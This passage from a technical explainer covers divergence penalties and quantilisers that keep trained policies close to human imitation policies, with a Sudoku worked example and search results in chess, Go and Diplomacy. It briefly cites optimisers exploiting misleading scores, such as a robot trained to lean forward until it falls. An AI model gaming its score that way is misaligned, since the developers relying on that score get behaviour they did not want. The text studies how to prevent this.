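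High orders can also be harder to train. Under a KL penalty, the objective has a single peak over the possible distributions. At α = 2, the example has another peak at (0.74, 0.22, 0.04), where v is 0.097, against 0.120 at the best policy. Gradual training from the imitation policy could stop at this lower peak. At α = ∞, the imitation policy is a peak, because every small move away from it adds more penalty than score. Sampling and ranking is therefore a better way to build a quantiliser than gradual training.

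The penalty weakens as α falls below 1 and almost disappears at α = 0, as the commenter orthonormal pointed out under the post. The order-0 divergence depends only on whether P leaves out actions that Q includes, so a policy that takes the best action 99% of the time and copies Q for the remaining 1% has zero penalty. Orders between 0 and 1 therefore range from near-pure maximisation to the KL solution.

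### Which way round to write KL

Developers who choose KL divergence have to decide whether the policy's distribution P or the human distribution Q comes first. D(P‖Q) penalises the policy for actions that humans are unlikely to take. D(Q‖P) penalises it for omitting actions that humans do take, and becomes infinite if the policy never takes an action that has nonzero probability under Q.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the best policy under both penalties. Under D(Q‖P) it is P(x) = γQ(x)/(λ − s(x)), where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example this gives (0.18, 0.04, 0.78), so the trick becomes 78 times as common as it is among people, compared with 43 times under D(P‖Q). Zhang and Ba show that switching to D(Q‖P) has the same effect as keeping D(P‖Q) and stretching the score so that the highest values count for more.

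The difference is larger for methods that only a machine would use. Suppose a fourth method has a score of 2, and Q gives it a probability of one in a million. With γ = 0.2, the best policy under D(P‖Q) uses it about 0.6% of the time. The best policy under D(Q‖P) uses it about 90% of the time, because keeping a little probability on each human method is enough to keep the penalty low. D(Q‖P) is therefore a poor choice if the main aim is to stop a system from inventing methods people wouldn't use. It suits systems that must remain capable of everything people do, such as a simulator that has to reproduce unusual drivers as well as typical ones.

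*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) reports that most practical systems for fine-tuning language models on human preferences use D(P‖Q). Behavioural cloning uses the opposite order, so adding a cloning loss to a reinforcement-learning objective amounts to penalising D(Q‖P). Generative Distributional Control, a fine-tuning method, also reverses the order, but measures divergence from the ideal policy P* rather than from Q. Korbak and colleagues report that its results are comparable to those of KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

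When Q is the target, papers on language models usually call D(Q‖P) "forward" or "mode-covering" KL and D(P‖Q) "reverse" or "mode-seeking" KL. Some papers use the α-divergences, which also range between these two KL divergences but are a different family from the Rényi divergences. Forward KL is at α = 1 in *APO* (2025) but at α = 0 in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), so anyone reusing a value of α needs to check the formula it came with.

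### Chi-squared and total variation

The chi-squared penalty is Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates it to the Rényi family by D_2 = ln(1 + χ²). D_2 and chi-squared rank policies by distance from Q in the same order, but chi-squared grows much faster because it lacks the logarithm. With γ = 0.2, the best policy in the example is (0.78, 0.19, 0.03), so the trick becomes only 3.4 times as common.

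Comparing penalties at the same γ is misleading, however, because their units differ. It is fairer to adjust the chi-squared weight until the policy earns the same average score as the KL policy, 0.58. This takes a weight of about 0.028, and the best policy is then (0.01, 0.81, 0.18). The chi-squared policy uses the rare trick far less than the KL policy does, but it almost never uses the standard method, which the KL policy uses 26% of the time. Which policy looks more human depends on whether the designer cares more about strange actions or missing ordinary ones.

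*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared the penalties in five environments where maximising the given score led to bad behaviour. Chi-squared often gave a higher true score than KL. The paper attributes this to chi-squared more strongly penalising actions outside the base policy's usual range. These results used the best weight for each penalty, which would be harder to find without access to the true score.

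In the same comparison, penalising differences in how often two policies reach each combination of situation and action consistently worked better than penalising only differences in their choices of action. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the ordinary KL penalty for tasks with several steps as the average difference in actions over the situations the trained policy reaches. This penalty can stay small even when the policy reaches situations that people would have avoided, provided it then behaves as Q predicts. For example, a driver might speed into a crowded junction and then brake normally.

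Total variation, which appears in safety guarantees, is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. When it is used as a training penalty with weight γ, moving probability from a worse action to the best one adds γ to the penalty per unit moved, however rare the best action is among people. The best policy therefore takes all the probability from every action whose score is more than γ below the highest, gives it to the best action, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. With γ = 0.2, the policy always uses the trick. With γ = 0.7, it uses the shortcut 9% of the time, as people do, and the trick the other 91%. The penalty can never exceed γ, so a high enough score will outweigh it.

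### Estimating the penalty from samples

Chess programs can compute a divergence exactly, since a position usually has only a few dozen legal moves. A language model has too many possible answers for this, so developers estimate the penalty from samples. They draw n answers from P, look up the probability of each under both models, and compute

(1/n) Σ [s(x_i) − γ·ln(P(x_i)/Q(x_i))]

In jessicata's post, one side of the equation for α → 1 mistakenly sums the log ratios without dividing by n, although the other side is correct. With 100 samples, code based on the faulty side would apply a penalty 100 times too strong. The post's sample formulas also leave out γ, which amounts to setting it to 1.

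At α = ∞ the estimate is the log of the largest ratio in the sample, so actions that the policy did not draw have no effect on it. Suppose the trained policy takes an action 1% of the time and Q gives it a probability of one in a million. The ratio is 10,000, and the true penalty is at least 9.2γ. A batch of 10 samples misses this action 90% of the time, and a batch of 100 misses it 37% of the time. A batch can miss the largest ratio but never exceed it, so the estimate is never too high and its errors cannot cancel out. The KL estimate is too low in some batches and too high in others, and is correct on average. jessicata expected a policy trained on the α = ∞ estimate to avoid making any action much more likely than Q does, but the estimate reliably prevents this only for actions that the policy takes often.

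Even a correct KL estimate can train the wrong behaviour. Training needs the gradient of the penalty, meaning how it changes as the policy changes, and a change in the policy also changes which samples appear. Zhang and Ba compare what happens when a program differentiates common estimates on samples it has already drawn:

| Estimate for each sample | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
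| ln(P/Q) | D(P‖Q) | Zero, so no penalty |
| ½·(ln(P/Q))² | Not a KL divergence | That of D(P‖Q) |
| ln(P/Q) + Q/P − 1 | D(P‖Q) | That of D(Q‖P) |

The estimate in the last row comes from GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason. The value a developer monitors estimates D(P‖Q), but the training pushes down D(Q‖P), which does less to discourage methods humans wouldn't use. The training of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, avoids this problem by subtracting the log ratio from the reward, so that the reinforcement-learning algorithm accounts for the sampling. Zhang and Ba also construct estimates with both the right value and the right gradient.

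InstructGPT's approach penalises each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, while GRPO's penalises each token only for its own divergence. Zhang and Ba recommend GRPO's penalty for long reasoning because it performs better. Its drawback for human-like problem solving is that it does not discourage early steps that lead to unhuman reasoning later.

### Whether the penalty costs too much

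*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects quantilisers as a practical safety measure. It argues that they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, so they would significantly reduce performance and probably not be worthwhile. It does not measure this reduction, and notes that most of the limited-optimisation methods it discusses have not been tested in frontier systems.

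The objection is strongest when the score is reliable. A chess engine that only has to win gains nothing from avoiding strong moves that people miss. In the worked example, the KL policy scores 0.58, although 1 is possible.

Limiting optimisation can improve results on the real task when the score is an imperfect guide. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary learned reward performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was designed to give low estimates for unfamiliar answers. This suggests that the penalty helped by compensating for errors in the score.

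Carey's experiments with quantilisers gave less favourable results. They used three tasks with misleading scores, involving a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The robot's score, for example, rewarded leaning forward, so the optimiser learned to lean until the robot fell over. Quantilisers beat the optimiser on the true score in all three tasks. The 0.01-quantiliser also did substantially better than plain imitation with the robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Mildly regularised search in board games provides stronger evidence that staying near human play can help.

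Someone who wants human-like solutions may also accept some loss of score to get them. Fixing γ instead of q can reduce that loss, because the restriction then varies with the spread of scores at each decision. With γ = 0.2 and evenly spread scores, the policy copies people when the scores differ by 0.4 or less, and chooses from the top 10% of their actions when the scores range from 0 to 4. A quantiliser with q fixed at 0.1 would discard 90% of human behaviour in both cases, even where doing so gained almost nothing.

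## Setting the weight, with a Sudoku worked in numbers

A larger penalty weight keeps the trained policy closer to the imitation policy Q, which should make its behaviour more human-like if Q imitates people well. If Q imitates them poorly, there may be no weight at which the trained policy solves problems as people do. jessicata raised this difficulty with a Sudoku example, which is easier to judge with numbers.

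### An imitation policy that cannot solve the puzzle

The system in the example can solve Sudoku, but not the way a person does, so training it to imitate people produces a Q that rarely finishes the puzzle correctly.

*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports that none of the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models tested could solve its Sudokus, even when the prompt suggested strategies. The reasoning models applied strategies step by step but failed to revise wrong inferences. All of these models are now out of date, and the reasoning models attempted only ten puzzles, but the results show how a solver can follow familiar steps without reaching the solution.

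Small errors are enough to cause this. A copy that gets each of 50 digits right 76% of the time completes the grid without a mistake about once in a million attempts. At 66% per digit, it does so about once in a billion.

P and Q have to be distributions over traces (whole sequences of steps), because the finished grid is the same whatever the method. Suppose a much better Q solved half its puzzles by human steps and one in a million by mass elimination. Measured on finished grids, a policy that always used elimination would have a divergence of 0.69, the same as a policy that always used human steps. On traces, the elimination policy's divergence would be 13.8.

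### What each weight buys

jessicata gave no numbers, so the probabilities here are made up for illustration, and the results are original arithmetic from the formulas for the best policies. Let Q solve the puzzle by a machine-like trace with probability 10⁻⁶ and by a human-like trace with probability 10⁻⁹. A solved puzzle scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

| γ | Solved under KL | D(P‖Q) under KL | Solved at α = ∞ | Human-like share of solutions |
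|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.2 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.072 | 52% | 6.5 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.0625 | 90% | 12.1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 100% | 0.1% |

Under KL, success rises smoothly and reaches 50% at γ = 0.0724. At α = ∞, the best policy either copies Q or solves every puzzle, and it jumps from the first to the second at that same weight. Intermediate policies are never best because each tenfold increase in the cap on P/Q adds the same 2.3γ to the penalty, but the first increase raises success only from one in a million to one in 100,000, while the last raises it from 10% to 100%.

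The two penalties share a threshold because restricting Q to a set of outcomes gives a policy whose divergence from Q doesn't depend on the order. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* proves that, at every order α, this divergence is minus the log of the probability Q gives to the set. For the set of solved puzzles it is 13.8, so solving every puzzle in this way is worth 1 − 13.8γ, which beats copying Q when γ is below 0.0724.

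jessicata expected the α = ∞ policy to be unlikely to solve the puzzle unless γ was very low, and the table agrees. The post also warned that at lower orders P may make some traces much more likely than Q does, which a quantiliser would not. But that advantage disappears here once the quantiliser starts solving puzzles, because its cap is then about a million. No policy that always solves the puzzle can avoid this. The successful traces together have about a millionth of the probability under Q, so at least some of them must become about a million times as likely.

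### Why the human-like share stays the same

The last column of the table follows from a general result about traces with equal scores. For any policy P, let P′ be the policy that gives each score the same total probability as P does, but divides it among the traces with that score in proportion to Q. P and P′ have the same average score, so only their penalties can differ.

The data-processing inequality, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* proves for every order, says that replacing detailed outcomes with coarser ones never increases the divergence. Here the coarse outcome is the group a trace belongs to. P and P′ have identical distributions over groups. For P′, the ratio P′/Q is also constant within each group, so its divergence is the same whether one looks at traces or only at groups. This gives

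D_α(P′‖Q) = D_α(P_groups‖Q_groups) ≤ D_α(P‖Q)

P′ therefore does at least as well as P. Among traces with equal scores, an optimal policy can always keep Q's proportions.

Under KL, the optimal policy must keep Q's proportions within each group. The divergence of P exceeds that of P′ by the KL divergence between P and Q within each group, averaged over the groups P uses, and this average is zero only when the proportions match. At α = ∞, a policy that solves every puzzle must also keep Q's proportions among successful traces, because every one of those traces has to be at the cap. The human-like share of solutions is therefore 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹), or about 0.1%, at every weight in the table.

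*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the same behaviour for language models under a KL penalty. When the score is 0 or 1, lowering the weight brings the best policy closer to Q restricted to its correct outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The best policy's solutions are therefore as human-like as Q's correct solutions, almost all of which are machine-like in the Sudoku.

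If Q imitates people well enough that 99% of its successful traces are human-like, and all successes score the same, 99% of the best policy's solutions will be human-like too. A developer should therefore try to measure that share before training. For the Sudoku, direct sampling would need about a million attempts to find one success and about a billion to find a human-like one. Calculating the probability that Q assigns to recorded human solutions takes less computation, but a few recordings aren't enough to determine the total probability of all human-like traces.

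*Sudoku-Bench* (2025) provides recordings of this kind, pairing transcripts with on-screen actions from the YouTube channel Cracking the Cryptic. The hosts explain each deduction aloud and typically take about an hour over a puzzle. They are experts solving variants of Sudoku, so a system for imitating beginners would need other data. Training on good human traces could make such traces more probable under Q, which is a more direct remedy than adjusting γ. In Christiano's "meeting halfway", people instead solve the puzzle in a way the system can copy.

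### Changing the score instead of the weight

Scores often favour one method, for example by rewarding speed. Suppose a machine-like solution scores 1 and a human-like one 0.9. Under KL, the odds of a human-like solution against a machine-like one are then multiplied by e^(−0.1/γ). The human-like share falls from 0.1% to about 0.037% at γ = 0.1 and 0.014% at γ = 0.05. Here a larger weight does raise the share, but only back towards 0.1%.

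A bonus for human-like traces can raise their share further. The machine-like trace is 1,000 times as likely as the human-like one under Q, so an even split needs a bonus of γ·ln 1000. At a weight of γ = 0.05, that is about 0.35 points, or about a third of the score for solving the puzzle. A bonus of 0.46 gives a 90% human-like share. With a bonus, lowering γ makes the policy more human-like because the bonus has more effect on the odds.

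GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this kind of calculation to preserve variety. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, raises the score of good outputs that are rare under Q until the best policy gives them the same probability as common ones. They note that lowering the weight cannot do this when the original scores are equal. The method does not need a judge of human-likeness, so it is unsuitable as the only remedy here. It would give a larger boost to a correct but bizarre trace that Q almost never produces than to a human-like one.

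Rewarding only human-like traces requires a judge that can recognise them very accurately. Suppose it accepts every human-like trace but also 1% of machine-like ones. Under Q, accepted machine-like traces then outnumber human-like ones by 10 to 1. The bonus multiplies both by the same amount, so however large it is, no more than one solution in 11 will be human-like. For most accepted traces to be human-like, the judge must wrongly accept fewer than one machine-like trace in 1,000.

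### Finding a weight

The right weight γ depends on the size of the scores, because multiplying both by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), a study of human reading, compared weights of 0, 5, 50 and 500. These were larger than usual for fine-tuning language models because the study's score, a negative squared error, had a large magnitude. Higher weights kept the model closer to where it started and produced smaller gains, though the model still improved on the baseline at 500.

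The same weight can also have very different effects on different imitation policies. For a score of 0 or 1 under KL, Dymetman gives the weight that produces a chosen success rate μ. If A is the success rate of Q, it is

γ = 1 / [ln(μ/(1−μ)) + ln((1−A)/A)]

For 90% success, γ should be 0.45 if Q already succeeds half the time, 0.23 if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.0625 for the Sudoku. Dymetman therefore recommends specifying the target success rate, which has a clear meaning, and calculating the weight from it. The calculation requires estimating A from a batch of samples, but a batch of 1,000 from the Sudoku's Q would almost certainly contain no successes.

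Where no formula applies, developers can train the system at several weights and compare the results. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) did this with two training algorithms, plotting the score on held-out data against the KL divergence at the end of training. A developer who wants human-like problem solving also needs a plot of the score against a measure of human-likeness. For the Sudoku, the first plot would show an ordinary trade-off, with success rising along with KL, but not that 99.9% of the solutions are machine-like. The second plot would show this if it used the share of solutions that pass a blind comparison with human traces.

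In the Sudoku, weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give success rates of about 0.0003%, 2% and 100%, so a sweep in factors of ten would skip nearly the whole transition. Equal steps in 1/γ are safer because, with a 0-or-1 score under KL, success rises from 10% to 90% as 1/γ increases by 4.4, for any Q whose success rate starts below 10%.

### Targets and budgets

A developer can also choose a target divergence and have the program adjust the weight during training to stay near it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* says this is common in fine-tuning on human preferences. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives a simple rule, which halves the weight when the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5 and doubles it when the divergence is above the target times 1.5. That paper measures divergence from the policy before the latest update. To limit departures from human behaviour, the developer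 must measure divergence from Q instead.

*Pixelis* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller, which adjusts the weight according to the current distance from the target, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The target is 0.15 per token, with an allowed range of 0.10 to 0.20. These small amounts add up over a long trace. At 0.15 per token, the total reaches 13.8 after 92 tokens, enough in the Sudoku to turn a solver that succeeds once in a million attempts into one that always succeeds.

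A target divergence works poorly with a penalty that makes the best policy jump as the weight changes. At α = ∞, the best policy in the Sudoku has a divergence of either 0 or 13.8. If training reached the best policy after each adjustment of the weight, a controller with a target of 7 would swing between those two values.

The third option is a total budget, which limits the divergence of the whole trace while training maximises the score within that limit. Under KL with a 0-or-1 score, Dymetman's formulas give the success rate that each budget allows. For the Sudoku, a budget of 1 allows about 10% success, 5 allows 41% and 10 allows 76%. With 13.8, the policy can solve every puzzle, almost always by the machine-like method. Solving every puzzle by the human-like method would take a budget of 20.7, because that trace has a probability of only 10⁻⁹ under Q. A budget between 13.8 and 20.7 is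 therefore enough for reliable solving by the machine-like method but not by the human-like one.

A budget has this meaning only if Q stays fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called ProRL that periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy, to prevent the accumulated divergence from dominating the objective and stalling training. But after the first replacement, the penalty no longer measures departure from people. If training reaches the KL optimum each time, two rounds at γ = 0.1 give the same result as one round at γ = 0.05. In the Sudoku, a single replacement would raise success from 2.2% to 99.8% without any change in the weight.

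### Signs that the weight is wrong

When the weight is too high, both the score and the divergence stay low, and reducing the weight improves the score. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a much larger KL weight than in its other runs. Training collapsed later, but accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method because the policy stayed too close to the base model.

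If reducing the weight changes nothing, something else is probably the cause. The formulas describe the best policy, but training may never find it. With the Sudoku's Q, a few thousand attempts would probably include no solved puzzle, so training would have no success to reinforce at any weight.

A weight can also be too high in some situations and reasonable in others. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examined imitation policies that predict a normal distribution over continuous actions, such as a robot's movements. Far from the demonstrations, these distributions can be much too narrow. For two normal distributions of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, so making both ten times narrower multiplies the penalty by 100. Setting a minimum width limits the penalty,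 but it still pulls the robot towards bad predictions. To fix this, the imitation policy has to predict wider distributions in unfamiliar situations.

A weight that is too low usually leads to a loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only opposes the score's pull towards a single outcome, and so needs careful tuning. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a similar loss of variety in methods of reasoning. They trained models from two families with five reinforcement-learning recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. Accuracy rose and then fell abruptly as the models lost access to different ways of solving problems.

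Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this concentration when the best method's lead in score is large enough relative to the weight. With γ = 0.05, a lead of 0.1 multiplies that method's odds by only 7, but with γ = 0.001, a lead of 0.01 multiplies them by 22,000.

A proposed warning signal measures how similarly a group of sampled answers would change the model's outputs in training. It is about 1 when the changes are unrelated and rises as they align. Under GRPO, the signal crossed its alarm level of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell, so it gives early warning without showing when the trouble will come. It also measures variety, not human-likeness, so a model that kept several machine-like methods and lost every human one might not set it off.

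Equal scores do not fully protect rare methods in practice, because a real model may be unable to represent the best policy. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols. A sequence is correct when its first and last symbols match, which gives nine correct sequences. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. At γ = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that use only one symbol. At γ = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The best policy would have given about half its probability to the six correct sequences that use two different symbols.

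A model that could represent the best policy also collapsed at low weights, but starting it from a solution trained at a moderate weight greatly reduced the problem. This is a reason to lower the weight gradually during a sweep instead of starting each run from Q. The collapse also makes 0.1% an optimistic estimate in the Sudoku, because a real system could easily lose the human-like method altogether.

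The KL penalty can stay small despite such a loss. If a policy drops a method people use 10% of the time and keeps the others in proportion, D(P‖Q) is only 0.105, but D(Q‖P) is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during training and found that raising the weight shrank D(P‖Q) drastically but reduced D(Q‖P) much more slowly. Developers who penalise D(P‖Q) should therefore also monitor D(Q‖P), using samples from Q, and check directly that the human methods they care about still appear.

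## Adding search to an imitation policy in chess, Go and Diplomacy

The imitation policy in the Sudoku example almost never reached a solution. In chess, an imitation policy is a better starting point for the mixed objective, because a model trained on human games usually puts a fair amount of probability on good moves. A program can look ahead from the likely human moves and shift probability towards those that turn out well.

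### Maia without search

The Maia chess models, each of which imitates players in one rating band, do not look ahead. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) based the models' neural network on AlphaZero's but left out search, because search tended to make predictions of human moves worse. Each model predicts best near its own band. The worst pairing uses the model of 1900-rated players to predict the moves of 1100-rated players, and it still matches 46% of them. No version of the engines Stockfish and Leela that they tested matched a higher share of moves at any human level.

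The strongest Maia may fall short of the people it copies because some of their moves come from calculation. A network can only reproduce such a move if features of the current position point to it. Suppose a player spends a minute finding a sacrifice that works because of a detail five moves later. Unless the network has learned to recognise that detail without search, it will spread its probability over several similar-looking moves, most of which may lose.

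### How tree search acts as a penalty

Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, explores possible continuations one path at a time. Starting from the current position, the program chooses a move, then a reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not examined before. A network estimates who will win from there, and the program uses the estimate to update the running average of every move on the path. After a fixed number of these playouts, it plays the move it tried most often, or picks a move at random with probability proportional to how often it tried each one.

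At each position along a path, the program picks the move with the highest value of

s(a) + c_puct · Q(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here s(a) is the average result of move a so far, Q(a) is its probability under the imitation policy, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves. The designer sets the constant c_puct. The second term starts high for moves that people often play and shrinks as the program tries them. An unlikely move therefore gets few tries unless its results are good.

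This rule doesn't look like a score minus a divergence, but Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately maximises one. Let P(a) be move a's share of the tries, counting one extra try for each of the k legal moves, and let

λ = c_puct · √N / (k + N)

The rule then becomes s(a) + λ·Q(a)/P(a). Apart from a term that is the same for every move, this is how fast the objective

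Σ P(a)·s(a) − λ·D(Q‖P)

rises when a's share grows. Each new try therefore goes to the move that improves the objective fastest, and the shares approach the best policy, P(a) = λQ(a)/(α − s(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty is the KL divergence with the human distribution first, which mainly discourages leaving out moves that people play.

In the derivation by Grill and colleagues, the objective has a minus sign in front of the divergence, and the divergence's weight shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search at the same c_puct moves further from human play. Jacob and colleagues, who applied this result to human-like play, print a plus sign instead, which, taken literally, would reward moving away from the human policy. Their main text also has the weight growing with √N, although one of their appendices gives the correct form.

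The experiments with Maia used 50 playouts, which gives N = 49 at the current position. Jacob and colleagues set k to zero because one extra try per legal move would dominate such a short search, so λ is simply c_puct/7. With two moves to choose from, the best policy favours the one people play less often when its score exceeds the other's by more than 2λ times the difference in their human probabilities. Scores run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At c_puct = 2, a move that people choose 10% of the time needs a lead of 0.46 over one they choose 90% of the time, or about 23 percentage points of winning chances. If people are split 55 to 45, a lead of 0.06 is enough. Search at this weight therefore mostly changes the choice between moves that people find about equally attractive, and otherwise overrides the usual move only when that move is a serious mistake.

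These figures describe the best policy, which 50 playouts only approximate. With 30 legal moves, Grill and colleagues' bound allows a move's share to be off by as much as 0.37.

The formula also shows why a c_puct value doesn't transfer between searches of different lengths. At 5,000 playouts, c_puct = 2 gives a weight of about 0.03, which is lower than any weight tested in the 50-playout experiments. To stay equally close to human play with a hundred times as many playouts, c_puct must be about ten times as large.

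### What search adds in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues ran this search on three existing Maia chess models and on a Go model they trained on about 73,000 professional games. In both games, the network that evaluates positions had also learned from human games. The first four columns of results show how often the model's most likely move matched the human's. The last two show how often the version with search beat the same model without it, counting a draw as half a win.

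| c_puct | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Go | Wins, Maia 1900 | Wins, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72% | 73% |
| 5 | **51.3%** | **52.9%** | 54.0% | 58.3% | 80% | 81% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | **54.3%** | **58.5%** | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94% | 96% |

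For the 1900 model and the Go model, every c_puct setting from 10 down to 1 improves both strength and the match with human moves over the unaided model. As in the earlier worked examples, any gain in score means moving further from Q. But Q is an imperfect copy of the players, so some of that movement brings the policy closer to how people play. At a c_puct of 0.5, the match falls below that of the unaided model, while the win rate keeps rising.

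The earlier finding that search harms prediction is probably due to how much weight the search was given. Jacob and colleagues note that previous work on chess used a standard engine's parameters, which are set for playing strength.

The gains are small, at one percentage point or less, but the standard errors are about 0.1 points. The predicted distribution over moves also improved. For the 1900 model, the average negative log probability of the human moves fell from 1.440 to 1.418 at c_puct = 2. This calculation used the exact best policy from the formula instead of each move's share of tries, because that share is zero for any move a short search never tries.

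The win rates are less informative about human strength. A model that draws its moves at random from its own predictions will sometimes play a bad one, so beating it 88% of the time doesn't show that the searching version plays at a 1900 level. These experiments included no games against people, so Jacob and colleagues' conclusion that search would close the gap with the human players is an inference. It is reasonable, because the opponent's weaknesses can't explain why search also improved the match with human moves.

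### Diplomacy, where everyone moves at once

Tree search relies on players taking turns, but in the board game Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A good order therefore depends on guessing what the other six will do. The players compete for 34 supply centres, but a player can rarely win without help. The research described here used the no-press version, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. In a drawn game, a player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

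Jacob and colleagues designed an algorithm for this setting called piKL-hedge. On each turn it works as follows:

1. An imitation policy trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Each simulated player starts with a policy over its own options and draws one of them.
3. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how good the resulting position is for each player. The program updates the average score s(a) that each option would have earned against the others' choices so far.
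4. Each player's new policy gives option a a probability proportional to exp[(s(a) + λ·ln Q(a)) / (κ + λ)], where κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.
5. After 512 rounds, the program averages the policies it used and draws its real orders from that average.

When κ is close to zero, the expression in step 4 becomes Q(a)·e^(s(a)/λ), the solution under a KL penalty. But in a game, s(a) depends on the other players, who are adjusting their own policies under the same kind of penalty. The program models its six opponents as playing much like the people in its data if λ is high, and as pure optimisers if λ is zero.

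The penalty here is D(P‖Q), which reverses the order used in tree search. Jacob and colleagues chose it for convenience and report that the exact form mattered less than having some reasonable penalty.

Two theorems describe the average policy. Under the first, its divergence from the imitation policy is, in the long run, at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. Scores in Diplomacy go up to 1, so λ = 0.1 guarantees a divergence of no more than 10. That bound is weak, because a divergence of 10 allows an action to be about 22,000 times as likely as it is among people. At λ = 0.001 the bound is 1,000, which rules out practically nothing.

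The second theorem covers two-player zero-sum games. If both players use the algorithm, neither could gain more than λ·β by switching to another strategy. Here β is the log of one over the smallest probability that the imitation policy gives to any option. If that probability is one in a thousand, β is 6.9, and the gain is at most 0.69 at λ = 0.1 and 0.007 at λ = 0.001. The theorem doesn't apply to Diplomacy, which has seven players and room for cooperation, so the case for piKL-hedge there depends on the experiments.

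In the main experiment, one copy of the program played against six copies of the imitation policy:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 14.3% (by symmetry) |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | **52.7%** |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| Same search, no penalty | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1 the program predicts human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy does, and Jacob and colleagues report that it scores 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001 it beats search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Programs trained by pure reinforcement learning predicted human orders poorly. One that learned entirely from self-play matched 29% of them, and one that started from a human policy matched 38%.

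In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, search never clearly predicted people better than imitation alone. A mild penalty raised the score. It made the simulated opponents more human-like, and because the real opponents were imitations of people, the program was planning against a more accurate model of them. A penalty that restricted only the program's own choices would probably have lowered the score. The advantage was smaller in a mixed pool of eight programs, where piKL-hedge averaged 32.9% and the best unpenalised search 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

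The cooperative card game Hanabi shows a similar effect. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints, with a top team score of 25. Without a penalty, two searching programs averaged 20.2 points together and matched only 25% of human moves. With a penalty weight of 0.5 they averaged 23.1 and matched 56%. Each program's search assumed that its partner would follow the imitation policy, and the penalty kept that assumption roughly true. (Weights in Hanabi are larger because the scores are.)

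### Training agents to play with people

Adding search at move time doesn't change a program's networks. Training them further through self-play could make them stronger, but in a cooperative game self-play can settle on conventions that no person uses. DORA, a program trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that starting self-play from an imitation policy helped but didn't prevent the drift away from human conventions. They penalised departures from the same human policy throughout self-play.

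Their second change was to replace the single λ with a range. In each round of planning, every simulated player draws its own λ, so some play almost exactly like the human data and others mostly pursue the score. One reason is that real opponents differ in how carefully they calculate. Another is that a single λ makes large mistakes too rare, which leaves the program less prepared for an opponent's blunder. Suppose, for illustration, that people find two options equally natural and one scores 0.1 less. If half the players have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 0.01, they choose the worse option about 13% of the time, the same as with a single λ of 0.054. But if the worse option scores 0.3 less, the mixed population still chooses it 2.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the single λ.

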